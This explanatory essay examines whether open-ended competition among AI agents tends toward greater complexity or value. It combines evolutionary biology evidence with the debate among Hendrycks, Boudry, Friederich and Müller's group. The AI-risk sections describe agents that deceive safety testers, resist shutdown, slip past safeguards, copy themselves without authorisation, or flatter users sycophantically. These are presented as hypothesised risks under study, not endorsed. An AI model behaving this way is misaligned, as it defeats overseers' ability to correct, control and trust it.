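# Does open-ended competition among AI agents tend toward greater value or complexity?

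## What is being claimed, and what would have to be true?

In open-ended competition among AI agents, many AI programs act on their own, copy themselves and change, and those that win more computing power, money or users multiply faster than the rest. Nobody chooses the winners, and there is no fixed end point. Some writers expect this competition to keep producing richer forms of mind and life, as they believe evolution has done on Earth. They combine a biological claim, that evolution makes things more complex, with an ethical one, that more complex things are better. Biologists disagree even about the biological claim. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea, 1996) lists Lamarck, Darwin and many later evolutionists as sharing the impression that complexity has generally risen, and George Williams, Richard Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould among those who came to doubt it.

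### The optimistic claim

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible. Its founders are Guillaume Verdon, who writes as "Beff Jezos", and a colleague who writes as "Bayeslord". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they treat life, intelligence and capitalism as one process of adaptation operating at several scales, and base this view on a thermodynamic argument about how matter captures energy. They describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and as following the "will of the universe". They think competition finds useful things better than top-down control does, and they see "no need to worry about creating 'zombie' forms of higher intelligence", meaning clever machines with no inner life, because conscious forms would outcompete these. They suppose that intelligence becomes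 conscious once it passes a certain scale.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his work on neural networks, described a similar future. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017) he predicted many kinds of AIs with partly conflicting goals, each trying to survive in "AI ecologies driven by intense competition and collaboration". He thought human minds copied into computers could keep up only by changing beyond recognition. He did not mind this, because he saw human civilisation as one step "on the path of the universe towards higher complexity". In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2017) he said that "we should be delighted to be part of such a gigantic process".

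The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin presented an older form of the idea in a wartime lecture, *Life and the Planets*. He ranked things by how many elements they contain and how tightly those elements are bound together. Atoms came at the bottom, followed by molecules, viruses, cells and animals, roughly the order in which they appeared. Counting atoms becomes hopeless for anything larger than a virus, so beyond that point he ranked things by consciousness, which he judged by the development of the nervous system. He justified the switch by claiming that complexity and consciousness always rise together. He concluded that humans were "the most advanced, and therefore the most valuable" things on the planet.

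Two features of that argument matter for modern versions of it. First, because Teilhard measured complexity by consciousness, nothing could rank as highly complex on his scale without being conscious. Second, he thought people would reach the next stage, a higher unity, through sympathy alone and not through competition. He believed that unity by coercion led towards the ant-hill. In *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization*, he described each step of a closely related argument as "more in the nature of an intuition".

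### The Panglossian view

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) calls this optimism the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who teaches that all is for the best. It holds that evolution's past success gives us good grounds to expect that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, will keep leading in desirable directions. Bostrom accepts that evolution has succeeded so far, taking life from mindless beginnings to language, science and longer lives. But he gives two reasons to doubt that this past success is good grounds for expecting more.

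One possibility is that life's success so far was luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its origin. Observers on the remaining 0.1% would look back on an unbroken record of progress, just as they would if life succeeded on every planet. We therefore cannot tell which hypothesis is true from the mere fact that we are here. Bostrom calls this problem an observation selection effect, and allows that a close study of the details of evolutionary history might get around it.

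His other reason applies even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable. The conditions that made consciousness and enjoyable activities useful to our ancestors may be temporary, and he sketches two futures in which competing minds grow more capable while everything people care about disappears. He predicts neither and recommends agnosticism.

Both objections apply to an inference from history, which an optimist can try to do without. Verdon and Bayeslord, for example, propose a mechanism that they believe would push towards greater intelligence even if history had gone differently. Whether such a mechanism exists depends first on what natural selection does.

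### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection needs very little to get going. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the result perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
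2. Differential reproduction: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population evolves as long as these conditions hold. Lewontin pointed out that they do not depend on any particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. The "individuals" can be molecules, cells or whole populations as well as organisms, and the conditions do not rule out software.

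His smallest example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose each strain starts from a single cell, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After ten hours the fast strain has doubled 30 times and the slow strain 20 times, so fast cells outnumber slow ones by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand. No cell has starved or harmed another, and the slow strain has grown to about a million cells. Selection has still happened, because the make-up of the population has changed. Scarcity, which most people associate with competition, can make the contest harsher, but selection does not require it.

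A variant's fitness is the number of copies or offspring it is expected to leave, relative to its rivals, and it depends on the surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. In one tube, a mutant and the original type were equally fit, since both doubled every minute. In another, the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, and the mutant was much fitter, doubling in 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1.

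High fitness is also no sign of merit. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but its success would not be a good thing. The same caution applies to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Verdon and Bayeslord use to support free competition. As they state it, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. That is a reason to think that variety speeds up adaptation, but the theorem has no term for complexity or value.

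### Open-ended evolution

Selection can also stop producing change. Once the fast strain has taken over the broth, nothing more happens unless a new mutation arises. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software and other media, call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new forms. Under one early definition, which *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces to a 1999 work by Taylor, the parts of such a system keep evolving into new forms and never settle at a best or stable position.

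Researchers disagree about how much more the term should require. According to López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, some think continual novelty is enough, while others reserve the term for systems whose complexity can grow without a limit fixed in advance. Random noise produces novelty forever, so López-Díaz and colleagues designed their own measure to fall to zero for novelty without any recurring pattern. A system can also be open-ended without natural selection. Packard and colleagues, in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), give the example of novelty search, an algorithm that keeps generating new results with no evident pressure to adapt. Nor does selection guarantee open-endedness, since the bacteria undergo selection without being open-ended.

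### Complexity

Biologists who try to measure complexity have mostly given up on the single scale that Teilhard wanted for everything from atoms to people. In *Evolution of Complexity* (2021), McShea describes two working senses. "Horizontal" complexity is the number of different kinds of parts at a given level, such as the number of cell types in an animal. "Vertical" complexity is the number of levels of parts within wholes, so an animal made of cells is one level above a free-living single cell. Many people have a third sense in mind, the number of different functions a system performs.

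McShea's 1996 definition measures complexity by the number of kinds of parts and deliberately ignores function, so a wrecked car and a compost heap both count as complex. He knew that many readers would find this perverse. He defended it on the grounds that biologists often do not know what a part is for, or whether it is for anything, and can count kinds of parts without deciding. He later argued in *Parts as proxies* that, under certain assumptions, the number of kinds of parts should correlate with the number of functions, and so can stand in for it when nobody knows how to count functions directly.

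The different senses of complexity can move in opposite directions. When single-celled organisms gave rise to animals and land plants, life gained a level of nesting, with cells inside larger bodies. McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, found fewer kinds of parts in the cells of animals and land plants than in free-living single cells. The body may take over jobs such as feeding and defence, so that selection for economy removes the cell parts no longer needed. In *Three Trends in the History of Life* (2016), he treats this loss as something that regularly accompanies a rise in levels.

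Many vertebrate lineages lost skull bones as they evolved, so their skulls became simpler by bone count. But studies reviewed in *Anatomical Network Analysis Shows Decoupling of Modular Lability and Complexity* found that the skulls became more complex when measured by how richly the bones connect. Bones with few contacts tended to disappear, and bones with many contacts tended to fuse.

McShea doubted that anyone could devise a useful measure of overall complexity. Similarly, a balloon is larger than a cannonball in volume but smaller in mass, and there is no fact about which is larger overall. Anyone who predicts that competition will make AI more complex has to say which kind of complexity they mean.

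### Value

Value is what is good for its own sake, unlike money, which is good only as a means. People disagree about what has value. Some count only pleasant experience, some count the satisfaction of desires, and others add friendship, knowledge or beauty, whether or not anyone enjoys them. On any of these views, we can ask whether competition among AI agents would leave more or less value. Bostrom's list of things that people enjoy for their own sake includes humour, love, art, conversation, scientific discovery, food, parenting and sport. Flourishing is a state in which beings whose welfare matters exist and live well.

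None of this restricts value to humans. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He thinks consciousness does matter, and he uses companies and states to show that something can be very complex without being valuable in itself. Most people value them only for what they do for the conscious beings inside them.

Most optimists don't need to claim that complexity is good in itself. They can say that complexity tends to bring consciousness and that consciousness makes the result worth having. The stronger claim is harder to defend. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), an essay with some sympathy for e/acc, imagines AIs that rearrange all the atoms in the solar system into one intricate crystal, and asks "to what end?" If the complexity that matters is the number of kinds of parts, anyone who values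 it for its own sake would also have to value a wrecked car about as highly as a working one.

### The four premises

With these terms in place, the optimistic claim comes apart into four premises:

1. AI agents left to compete would form an evolving population.
2. Such populations grow more complex.
3. The growth continues.
4. What grows is valuable, or reliably brings something valuable with it.

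AI agents would form an evolving population only if they differed from one another, the differences affected how many copies each agent left, and the copies inherited those differences. These are Lewontin's conditions again, and whether they hold depends on how people and machines would build, run and copy agents.

The claim that a population grows more complex can refer to its most complex member or to its average. McShea treats these separately because either can change without the other. The average can rise even when nothing favours complexity, because lineages that start near the lowest possible level have more room above them than below. Whether growth continues is a separate question, since a population might become more complex for a long time and then reach a ceiling. McShea suggests that a ceiling would show up as a levelling off in the complexity of the most complex members.

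Bostrom attacks the premise about value. He grants for the sake of argument that complexity keeps increasing, and asks whether anyone whose welfare matters would be left. Verdon and Bayeslord answer that unconscious intelligence would lose the competition. Teilhard's answer is that consciousness increases with complexity. Either answer supports the optimistic claim only if competition increases the kind of complexity that brings consciousness. If competition multiplied the kinds of modules in AI systems but consciousness depended on something else, the added complexity would give no reason to expect more conscious minds.

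The claim needs all four premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole claim has about a 41% chance. If any premise is false, we lose the reason to expect competition among AI agents to produce a good outcome by itself. The outcome could still be good, since people might build valuable minds by design, and simple creatures can live well.

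## Would AI agents evolve by natural selection?

The best-known argument that AI agents would evolve by natural selection is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He starts from Lewontin's three conditions and expects AI agents to evolve. Unlike the optimists, he expects the winners to be bad for people.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks thinks AIs will easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary, because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different jobs. They will differ in fitness, because people copy and imitate the products that work best. Heredity, which he calls retention, only requires each generation to resemble the one before, so AI systems do not need offspring in the ordinary sense. This resemblance can arise when developers modify an old system, when one AI imitates another,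 or when engineers train a new model from scratch but reuse data and designs that worked. In one of his examples, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which it built on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a competitor.

The process could also be quick, because the amount of evolutionary change depends on the number of generations. Hendrycks imagines several AI generations passing within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime.

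Hendrycks also argues that competition would favor less scrupulous agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has every option the law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones. It may seldom use those, but it does better when breaking the law is profitable. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown to have a similar advantage. One careful developer could not prevent this, since others would build less scrupulous agents and outcompete it. Once AIs design their own successors, human intentions would have less and less influence.

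Hendrycks calls the winning traits "selfish", in roughly the biologist's sense. Behaviour is selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish, and an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of AIs that help people build cleverer but less well understood AIs.

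A definition this broad makes the claim easier to defend but less alarming. Spreadsheets, for example, took over work from bookkeepers without raising fears that they would resist deletion. Hendrycks's frightening conclusion requires selection to favour deception and power-seeking in particular, and whether it does depends on who or what does the selecting.

### Domestication

Replying to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI could meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dogs meet them too. Dogs varied, inherited their traits and left different numbers of puppies. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for obedience and gentleness, and killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so the result was close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of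 natural selection. They say he shows that AIs fit a minimal definition, which includes dog breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

One test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. A farmer who decides which cows breed has domesticated them, while most house cats choose their own mates and are only partly domesticated. Animals that regain control of their own reproduction have gone feral. By this test, AI is domesticated so far, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild with small changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AIs play a growing part in designing their successors, but people still control AI reproduction because they decide which systems to build and release.

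Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous. An army could select AIs for killing efficiently, and they would count as domesticated as long as the army controlled which ones it copied. Ordinary customers' choices could also cause problems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and predicts that AI selected for usefulness will be sycophantic, telling people with unrealistic beliefs that they are right.

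Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Every evolving population has a place in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately parents copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because, although some spread faster than others, they have no source of mutations. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to be far from the standard biological case too, mainly because intelligent designers create many of the variants and choose among them.

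An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its hiding cannot explain how selfishness evolved. But selection can spread a trait it did not create. Training might make a few systems deceptive by accident, and if testers missed them, developers would copy them along with the rest. Their better reply is that a truly Darwinian build-up of selfishness would take many generations, and developers would have to fail at every stage to notice the trait and select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

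### How AI differs from living things

To show that his argument does not depend on biology, Hendrycks points to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations. In words and symbols:

change in the average = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how many descendants it leaves, W is the average of w, and d is the average difference in the trait between an individual and its descendants. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The remaining term measures change between parent and offspring.

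If a population has 50 reckless agents that each leave three copies and 50 cautious agents that each leave one, the next generation has 150 reckless agents and 50 cautious ones. Selection has raised the reckless share from 50% to 75%. If developers then repair a third of the reckless copies, making them cautious, the share falls back to 50% despite strong selection. Mutation in living things is rarely large or directed enough to do this. Redesign in AI can also add to selection, for example if hurried developers strip out safeguards or agents rewrite their own copies to spread faster.

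Accidental mutation, however, may hardly matter for AI agents. Boudry and Friederich cite an estimate that animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells make at most about one error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy. Those few errors are still an important source of variation. A computer can check a copied file against the original and discard a faulty copy, which would stop random mutation almost completely. Bostrom points out that evolution would still continue, because digital minds could change by recombining their parts and by learning.

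Agents could also pass on what they learned, since a copy can begin with everything the original knew, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his skill. In the mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), natural selection alone can be extremely slow when the best-adapted lineage starts out rare. Adaptation is faster when descendants inherit learned improvements, and faster still when agents generate and select variants themselves, provided that learning works well enough.

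AI developers also borrow from competitors, so a useful design can spread from one lineage to another. Boudry and Friederich think this mixing weakens natural selection. It may, but bacteria swap genes across lineages too, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

A large population of agents may also vary less than you'd expect from its size. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and thousands of agents can run on the same model with different instructions, memories and tools. Selection on the instructions alone can change how agents behave, as it did in Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues' *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), but it can only bring out what the model can already do. A company can also change the whole population at once by replacing the model, though it has much less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download,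 copy and modify.

### Can people stay in control?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract distinguishes breeder settings, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem settings, in which selection arises from an open environment. The claim that open-ended competition tends toward greater value or complexity is about ecosystem settings. Skilled breeders might well produce complex and valuable AIs, but their success would be little evidence of what unsupervised competition produces.

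Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think breeding can fail too. People bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which don't help an animal escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers expect this selection to make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. They also warn that imperfect control can backfire, because if a few agents get past a safeguard and multiply, their descendants will be good at getting past it, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete. An agent wouldn't have to be intelligent to do harm, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts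 without any intelligence.

Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). In the essay, he agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks it is further away than the three researchers believe. They had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a sign that AI development was moving towards an ecosystem setting. Boudry replies that an agent's chances of leaving descendants depend mostly on its scores in coding tests, which humans chose.

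He also doubts that intelligence makes machines harder to control. Programmers have selected chess programs for better play for decades, and the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an AI agent may be able to write code, spend money and operate other computers. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect companies to want systems that understand their own situation, because such systems would be more powerful.

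Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that domestication assumes central control, whereas many people can copy and modify open-weight models. Boudry replies that domestication was usually decentralized, since thousands of separate breeders produced dogs and medieval crops. He argues that when many breeders have different tastes, all AIs are less likely to converge on one selfish type. He may be right about convergence, but selfish AIs could be dangerous without it. If one user out of thousands releases an agent that copies itself freely, the others cannot undo that by breeding gentle agents.

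Boudry finds it plausible that something like this is bound to happen eventually, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. He still supports banning the release of self-copying agents.

In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defend their claim that even breeding can fail. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests may never reveal rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, developers running 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing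 any genetics. But unlike a dangerous dog, a faulty AI model can have many copies, all with the same fault.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that this leverage could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human text. He says a moth's false markings help its genes spread, whereas a deployed language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

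That is doubtful for models still awaiting release. If a company releases the models that pass its safety tests and discards the rest, a model that misleads the testers will be copied more, whatever goals it has, if any. Boudry has a stronger point when he says that companies retrain models when they find deception. But retraining selects only against the kinds of deception that companies can detect.

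Müller and colleagues also cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without authorisation. They think this copying makes uncontrolled evolution possible but is not yet a product of it. They want regulation now, on the precautionary principle that uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is grave. Boudry objects that precaution has a poor record because it tends to ignore what people lose by going without a technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

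Neither side says how a regulator could tell when a breeder setting has turned into an ecosystem setting. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each system of agents for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its own instructions or merging with other models.
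- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, profits or success at avoiding controls.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through web browsers or cloud computers.

They also want developers to keep lineage records, so that investigators can trace where an agent's instructions and modifications came from. The list shows that developers could leave the breeder setting gradually, by adding features such as a memory or a cloud account, without ever deciding to release agents from their control. But the thresholds that Rana and Singh suggest are bans, such as one on unsupervised self-deployment, and required safeguards, such as shutdown tests planned in advance. Rana and Singh do not say how much persistence or variation would be too much.

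### Does the danger depend on selfishness?

Hendrycks, Boudry, and Müller's group all worry mainly about selfish agents. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao disagree in a 2026 article in Philosophy of Science, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues give a small example of harm without selfish motives. In one of their simulated markets, selection for cheap answers also produced wrong ones, though no agent was pursuing its own interest. If harm can arise this way, breeding agents to be docile would not be enough to prevent it.

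Selection can also favour agents that help people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a world in which AIs' reproduction depends on what humans give them in return. In this model, selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone. But according to Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation*, the philosopher Brendan Kelter found that the more influence AI systems have over the environment they share with us, the less beneficent they tend to become. The two results are compatible, since AIs might evolve to be helpful while they need people to spread, then lose the trait once they can shape their surroundings for themselves.

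## Did selection push life towards greater complexity?

Life began with single cells and now includes whales and oak trees, so the most complex organisms are more complex than they used to be. Nearly all biologists accept this, but they disagree about whether selection favoured complex organisms over simple ones. If it usually did, the history of life gives some support to the premise that competing populations grow more complex. If complexity rose for another reason, an optimist about AI has to show that this reason would also apply to AI agents.

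### Spreading away from a floor

Gould argued that complexity would have risen even if selection had not favored it. The first organisms were about as simple as a living thing can be, so their descendants could become more complex but not much simpler. As lineages multiplied and changed, some became far more complex, which raised the average, while bacteria stayed near the minimum and still thrive.

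McShea used a computer model to distinguish a passive trend towards complexity from a driven one, which is the explanation most people have in mind. Each run starts with a single lineage. At every time step, each lineage may become more complex, become less complex, split in two or die out. In a passive trend, increases and decreases in complexity are equally common, but lineages cannot fall below a minimum. In a driven trend, increases within lineages are more common than decreases, and average complexity rises with or without a minimum.

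A simpler version leaves out splitting and extinction. Every lineage starts at a complexity of 0 and moves up or down one unit at each of 100 steps. A step that would take it below 0 has no effect.

| | Even odds | 60% odds of a step up |
|---|---|---|
| Average complexity at the end | about 7.5 | about 22 |
| Lineages that finish at 4 or lower | about 38% | about 2% |
| Lineages that finish at 0 | about 8% | about 0.2% |

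When a step up is as likely as a step down, nothing favours complexity, but the average still rises because the floor blocks some steps down and no steps up. Among a thousand such lineages, the highest usually finishes above 30. Its next step is still as likely to be down as up, though someone who saw only its history might think something had been pushing it upward. When the chance of a step up is 60%, nearly the whole group moves up, and the highest lineage will on average keep rising.

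Gould's explanation also depends on where a population starts. An AI agent that runs on a large language model is already far more complex than the simplest program that could copy itself. Undirected change could therefore make its descendants simpler as easily as more complex.

The terms "passive" and "driven" don't identify a trend's cause. Selection can be strong in every lineage of a passive trend, as long as it favours complexity in some and simplicity in others. A driven trend might result from the way bodies develop, without selection. Finding a bias towards greater complexity is therefore only a first step towards showing that selection favoured it.

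### How to tell the trends apart

The easiest test is whether the minimum complexity in a growing group rises over time. If it does, the trend is probably driven, since undirected change would have left some lineages near the floor. But McShea points out that a stable minimum proves little, because a weak bias can leave it where it was. In the example, about one lineage in 500 is still at 0 even at 60% odds, so the minimum of a group of several thousand would not have moved. The test also fails when a group is shrinking, because its simplest members may die out by chance, which raises the minimum whether or not the trend is driven.

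Comparing ancestors with their descendants is more powerful, because it shows the direction of individual changes. Increases should outnumber decreases in a driven trend and equal them in a passive one. The ancestors have to come from well above the floor, as *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates with a hypothetical family tree. A lineage at the floor can only go up, so a sample of such lineages would show only increases even if the trend were passive. Palaeontologists also rarely know which fossil species was the ancestor of which, so they often pair earlier and later relatives instead.

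This comparison misses one kind of trend. If complex groups split into new species more often than simple groups, or die out less often, average complexity rises even if no lineage tends to become more complex. Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, call this clade sorting and treat it as separate from passive and driven change. Complexity could still give a group an advantage, but the advantage would be in forming new species or avoiding extinction.

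The subclade test needs no record of ancestors. In many groups, most species are fairly simple and a long tail of species is much more complex, so the distribution is skewed. If the floor causes the skew, a subgroup far above the floor should be spread evenly around its own average, but if a force acting on all lineages causes it, the subgroup should be skewed too. The test doesn't help where there is little skew, so it would miss the bias in the 60% version of the example, where nearly all lineages have left the floor and lie fairly evenly around 22.

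A trend can also be passive at one scale and driven at another. Suppose almost all lineages are equally likely to become more or less complex, but one founds a group in which each change has a 60% chance of being an increase. Across life as a whole, the minimum stays at 0 and most ancestor-descendant pairs show no bias, but pairs within that group show a clear one. Conversely, McShea describes a bias that acts only on the rare occasions when a new group arises, perhaps with an extra level of nesting, as when cells first formed bodies. Such a bias would raise the average across groups even if lineages within each group had no tendency to rise.

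### The evidence from animals

When McShea reviewed the evidence in 1996, the number of cell types was the only measure that researchers could apply to all animals. The highest number had risen since animals first appeared and the lowest had not changed, which fits either kind of trend. The counts were also biased. Biologists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, more closely than other animals, so they have probably identified more cell types in them. The counts came from living species, so they could miss ancient animals that had more cell types than their living relatives. McShea thought the data might fit a rapid early increase followed by little change.

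Most other studies measure a single structure with repeated parts, such as a spine or a row of legs. McShea warned that nobody had tested whether such a structure reflects the complexity of the whole animal. Researchers had also tended to choose groups in which they could already see a trend, although decreases are common too, as in the many parasites that have lost parts. He concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism". Researchers have since gathered better evidence, and the results differ between groups of animals.

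#### Spines

McShea's own test used mammal backbones. He counted a spine as simple if its vertebrae were identical, and as complex if they differed greatly or followed an irregular pattern. He measured the vertebrae of about 30 modern mammals in six dimensions and compared them with those of their ancestors, according to Pobojewski's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*. Discover's *Onward and Upward* adds that the comparisons covered squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins, and spanned about 30 million years. Most comparisons showed no significant change, and the rest included about as many decreases in complexity as increases.

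Mammals nevertheless have much more varied vertebrae than fish do, so spines must have become more complex at some point. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce, 2019) looked for that point by adding older fossils. The study measured the spines of 35 living mammals and 15 extinct animals from the line that led to mammals, then compared seven models of how those spines evolved. A random walk and a steady upward trend fitted worst. The best model had two jumps. One came with the cynodonts, the group from which mammals arose, and the other with a large branch of placental mammals that includes humans, mice and whales.

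In the model, spines fluctuate around an optimum between the jumps. If the model is right, selection favoured more complex spines only on particular occasions. Jones and colleagues suggest that the first jump came when cynodonts began to use more oxygen and lead more active lives. Even then, complexity did not rise in every respect. The vertebrae came to differ more overall, but neighbouring vertebrae became more alike.

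Li and colleagues studied 1,136 living mammal species and did find strong evidence of a trend towards more complex spines, though they too found that it came in steps. They disagree with McShea partly because they measured complexity differently. Their indices depend on how many vertebrae each region of the spine has and how evenly the vertebrae are divided among the regions, so a spine with nine chest vertebrae and eight in the lower back counts as more complex than one with twelve and five, whatever the shapes of the bones. Li and colleagues also estimated the spines of ancestors from those of living species, a method that is least reliable when there is a trend. Their result does not overturn McShea's, since vertebrae could become more evenly divided among regions without becoming more different in shape.

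#### Ammonoid shells

Ammonoids were swimming molluscs with coiled shells, related to the living nautilus. Walls divided the shell into chambers, and each wall met the outer shell along a line called a suture. Early sutures were fairly smooth, while many later ones branched like ferns. Textbooks used this change as an example of rising complexity.

Boyajian and Lutz (1992), in *Evolution of biological complexity*, measured the sutures of more than 600 ammonoid species by their fractal dimension, which is higher for more jagged lines. Average complexity rose from the Devonian period to the Triassic, then stayed level or fell slightly until the ammonoids died out. Simple sutures kept appearing throughout. In ancestor-descendant pairs, the descendant was no more likely to be complex than simple, and genera with complex sutures lasted no longer than others, so by these tests the rise was passive.

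One of the seven orders, the prolecanitids, shows a different pattern when studied by itself. More than 90% of its descendant genera had more complex sutures than their ancestors, and the bias also appears within subgroups. This is a driven trend within a larger passive one, and it occurred in an important group, since the prolecanitids were the ancestors of the later ammonites. However, complex prolecanitid genera did not last longer than simple ones, so better survival of whole genera probably did not cause the bias.

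*Evolution of complexity and natural selection* covers 682 sutures from 204 ammonoid genera of the Cretaceous, the last period in which ammonoids lived. In these later ammonoids, by contrast, genera with complex sutures lasted longer, but average complexity did not rise. The simpler genera appeared and disappeared quickly, while the upper end of the range stayed comparatively stable. An optimist therefore can't conclude that complexity will increase just because it helps survival.

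#### Crustacean limbs

The best evidence for a driven trend comes from crustaceans, which include crabs and shrimps. A crustacean's limbs may all be alike or may specialise in tasks such as swimming, walking and feeding. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much an animal's limbs differed from one another in 66 major groups, using a fossil record of more than 500 million years. These differences increased over time. To check whether the trend was due only to the success of a few complex lineages, they paired extinct groups from the Palaeozoic, the era that ended about 250 million years ago, with living relatives. The living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the index used. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more pairs would show an increase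 only about 2% of the time.

New groups also tended to have more kinds of limbs than the average at the time, and groups that died out tended to have more limbs of the same kind. This suggests that differences in survival reinforced the rise within lineages. Adamowicz and colleagues call the trend "probably driven", and their caution is sensible because the Palaeozoic members of the pairs may have had nearly uniform limbs. If so, they were close to the minimum variety, and even undirected change would have produced more increases than decreases.

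The crustacean result may not extend to other arthropods, the wider group that includes crustaceans. In data on free-living aquatic arthropods that McShea reviews, the average and maximum number of limb types rose for roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off, although the number of kinds of arthropod kept growing. He interprets the levelling off as a possible ceiling. In a small sample of trilobites, which are extinct marine arthropods, *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’* found that older genera were generally more complex than younger ones on all three of its measures. Adamowicz herself, in Science 2.0's *Increased complexity*, stressed that bacteria remain among the most successful living things and that the crustacean trend does not describe all of life.

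#### Body size

The fossil record documents body size much better than complexity. Cope's rule holds that lineages tend to evolve towards larger size. Even horses, the classic example, fit the rule only loosely. They changed little in size for the first 35 million years of their history, and after that some lineages grew while others shrank.

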